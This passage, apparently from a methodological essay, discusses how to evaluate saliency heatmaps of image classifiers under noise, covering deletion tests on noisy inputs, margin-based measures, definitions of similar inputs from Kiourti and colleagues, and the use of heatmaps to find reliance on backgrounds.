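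In this example, the maps pass both of those checks but fail the remaining one. The less robust model's maps are almost as stable, so a correlation of 0.82 doesn't distinguish a model that withstands the noise from one that doesn't. A less robust model is the most relevant baseline for a robustness claim, and the PIXEL figure lacked one.

The authors can also test whether the maps predict individual flips. They would repeatedly pick a flipped copy and an unflipped copy at random and check which has the less similar map. If the flipped copy has the less similar map in about half of the draws, the maps predict flips no better than chance. The authors should run the same test with the clean margin and report what the map adds to it.

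### Deletion tests on the noisy inputs

Chefer and colleagues tested their maps on intact photographs. A method that is faithful on those can still fail on noisy ones, and comparing the two maps would then mean comparing a faithful map with an unfaithful one. To check for this, researchers can repeat the deletion test on the noisy copies, with a random deletion order as the control. The result will be hard to interpret where noise has already pushed the model's score close to its minimum, because deletion can then lower the score only slightly.

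A deletion test should measure the same quantity that the heatmap explains. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 1 to the logit of class c, and 3.2 and 0 to the logit of a rival class d. The model predicts c, by 4 to 3.2, and a correct map for c ranks the first feature higher. But removing the first feature leaves c ahead, by 1 to 0, while removing the second puts d ahead, by 3.2 to 3. A test that counts changed predictions would therefore penalize the map even though it is correct. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses a similar argument to conclude that accuracy is a poor measure in deletion tests, even for a linear model.

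Measuring a single logit instead would bring back the flaw that Srinivas and Fleuret found in logit-based tests. Mapping the margin and measuring how far it falls avoids both problems. In the example, the contributions to the margin are −0.2 and 1, so the second feature ranks first, and removing it flips the answer.

### Which inputs count as similar

Most stability scores compare heatmaps of inputs that have similar pixel values. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that images that look alike to a person can be far apart for the model. In one of their examples, a classifier mislabeled about half of roughly 1,000 copies of an image with uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when the limit was raised to 0.06. If the heatmaps of those copies differ from the original's, the heatmap method may be accurately reflecting the model's fragility.

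They therefore count an input x̃ as similar to x only if it meets two conditions:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ,

where F_y is the logit of the class predicted for x. To find such inputs, they train a small image generator for each image, which also has to keep the predicted class the same. The stability score is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of the generated images.

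Kiourti and colleagues tested this on well-trained and deliberately undertrained networks, which were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. An older score ranked Integrated Gradients as the least stable method on the well-trained network but fourth on the undertrained one. The new score ranked the methods in the same order on both networks. They take this as a sign that the new score measures the method and not the model.

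Agarwal and colleagues share the concern, but their refined scores adjust for the change in the model instead of narrowing the set of inputs. They do this partly because a model can reach the same label through different internal computations, and a condition on the output alone can't detect this difference.

The argument is sound for choosing between heatmap methods, because a method shouldn't be rated lower when the model it explains is fragile. But using the same filter to support a claim about the model's robustness is a mistake, because it hides the predictions that flip.

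The definition also follows only one logit, so it can miss noise that leaves that logit alone but raises another class's until the margin is almost gone. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately set δ high, at 5.0 in their printed examples, to admit nearly everything short of a misclassification. At that setting, the condition may add little to the older rule that the predicted class must stay the same. A limit on the change in margin would be stricter and closer to their stated aim.

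Authors don't have to choose one definition, because they can compute map similarity for every noisy copy and report it separately for copies with a similar margin, copies with a much smaller margin, and copies whose answer flipped. If the maps differ where the margin barely moved, either the heatmap method is unstable or the model has switched to other evidence. If the maps stay alike where the answer flipped, they probably don't show what changed it. Authors shouldn't choose a method by how steady its maps are. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second steadiest method they tested but had the lowest fidelity, their measure of faithfulness.

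### Where heatmaps are useful

Heatmaps are most useful after the flip rate, which measures how often the model fails, has revealed a problem. They can then suggest where in the image to look. In the tutorial, the correlation for the cat turned slightly negative under the strongest shake, so some regions that had counted in favour of "cat" may have started to count against it. One picture is weak evidence, but it gives a developer specific regions to examine in other pictures of cats.

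Heatmaps can also reveal signs that a model relies on a background or an artefact. In Müller's review, they helped people most with this task. But a heatmap alone can only raise suspicion, because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps could highlight a text tag that the network ignored. Erasing the tag and recording how the answer changes shows whether the network relies on it.

The maps can then help the tester choose the next experiment. Suppose a classifier often stops recognising dogs under noise, and in most of the failures the relevance lies on the lawn. The tester can add noise to the lawn alone, and then to an equal number of pixels on the dog alone. A flip rate of 20% for the lawn and 3% for the dog would confirm that the classifier depends on the lawn, and more training photographs of dogs indoors might help. If the two rates are about equal, the map suggested the wrong cause,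 and the tester can try another.
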